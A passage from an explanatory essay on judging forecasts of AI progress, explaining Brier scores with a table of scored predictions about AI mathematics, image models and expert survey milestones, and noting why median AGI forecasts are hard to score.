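Todd's results are also closely related to one another. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's horizon all improved when developers trained models to reason, and revenue rose partly because the same models could write code. Anyone who doubted in early 2025 that the faster trend would last would have forecast too low on most of these. Under the formula used earlier for correlated forecasters, five outcomes whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about one and a half, independent tests. The 0.6 is a guess, but any plausible correlation leaves very few independent tests.

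Nobody has a proven record of forecasting as far ahead as 2032, some 2,000 days away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters told events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that researchers now need to find out how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of question.

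### Scoring a probability

"Missed" and "came true" are crude grades for a forecast that gave a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem by December 2027. If the September proof holds up, his score is (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. If AI had solved no such problem by the deadline, he would have scored 0.005.

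| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd: major unsolved maths problem by December 2027 | 7% | Apparently | 0.86 |
| Metaculus: an image model wins Alexander's bet in 2023 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Aidan McLau: an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| AI Impacts' 2016 survey: machines better at every task by 2025 | 10% | No | 0.01 |

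Metaculus's forecast about pictures was too early and Todd's about mathematics was too late, but they received nearly the same penalty. McLau's forecast, also from *2025 in AI predictions*, counts as false under yes-or-no scoring, which gives no credit for the fact that an AI apparently solved such a problem only nine months after his deadline.

One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster was unreasonable. If Todd had given a 7% chance to each of 20 unrelated events and had been perfectly calibrated, there would still have been about a 77% chance (1 − 0.93^20) that at least one of them happened. The score becomes informative only when averaged over many forecasts. Still, forecasters get the best expected score by honestly reporting the probability they believe.

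The largest set of forecasts scored in this way comes from the 2016 survey. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and write a bestselling book by 2049. They also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, from early 2023, reports an average Brier score of 0.21 for their median forecasts on these milestones. The score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

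The researchers' timing was therefore about right on average up to early 2023, so the large underestimates in Todd's data are fairly new. Still, a score of 0.21 isn't much better than they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The score covers only what AI systems had done publicly, and companies may have reached some milestones without announcing them.

The most quoted AGI forecasts are medians, which give a 50% chance of AGI by a certain date. When that date arrives, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI exists. To be scored usefully, forecasters have to publish other points on their probability curve, and those dates also take time to arrive. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. That forecast will soon score 0.81 if machines do so and 0.01 if they don't.
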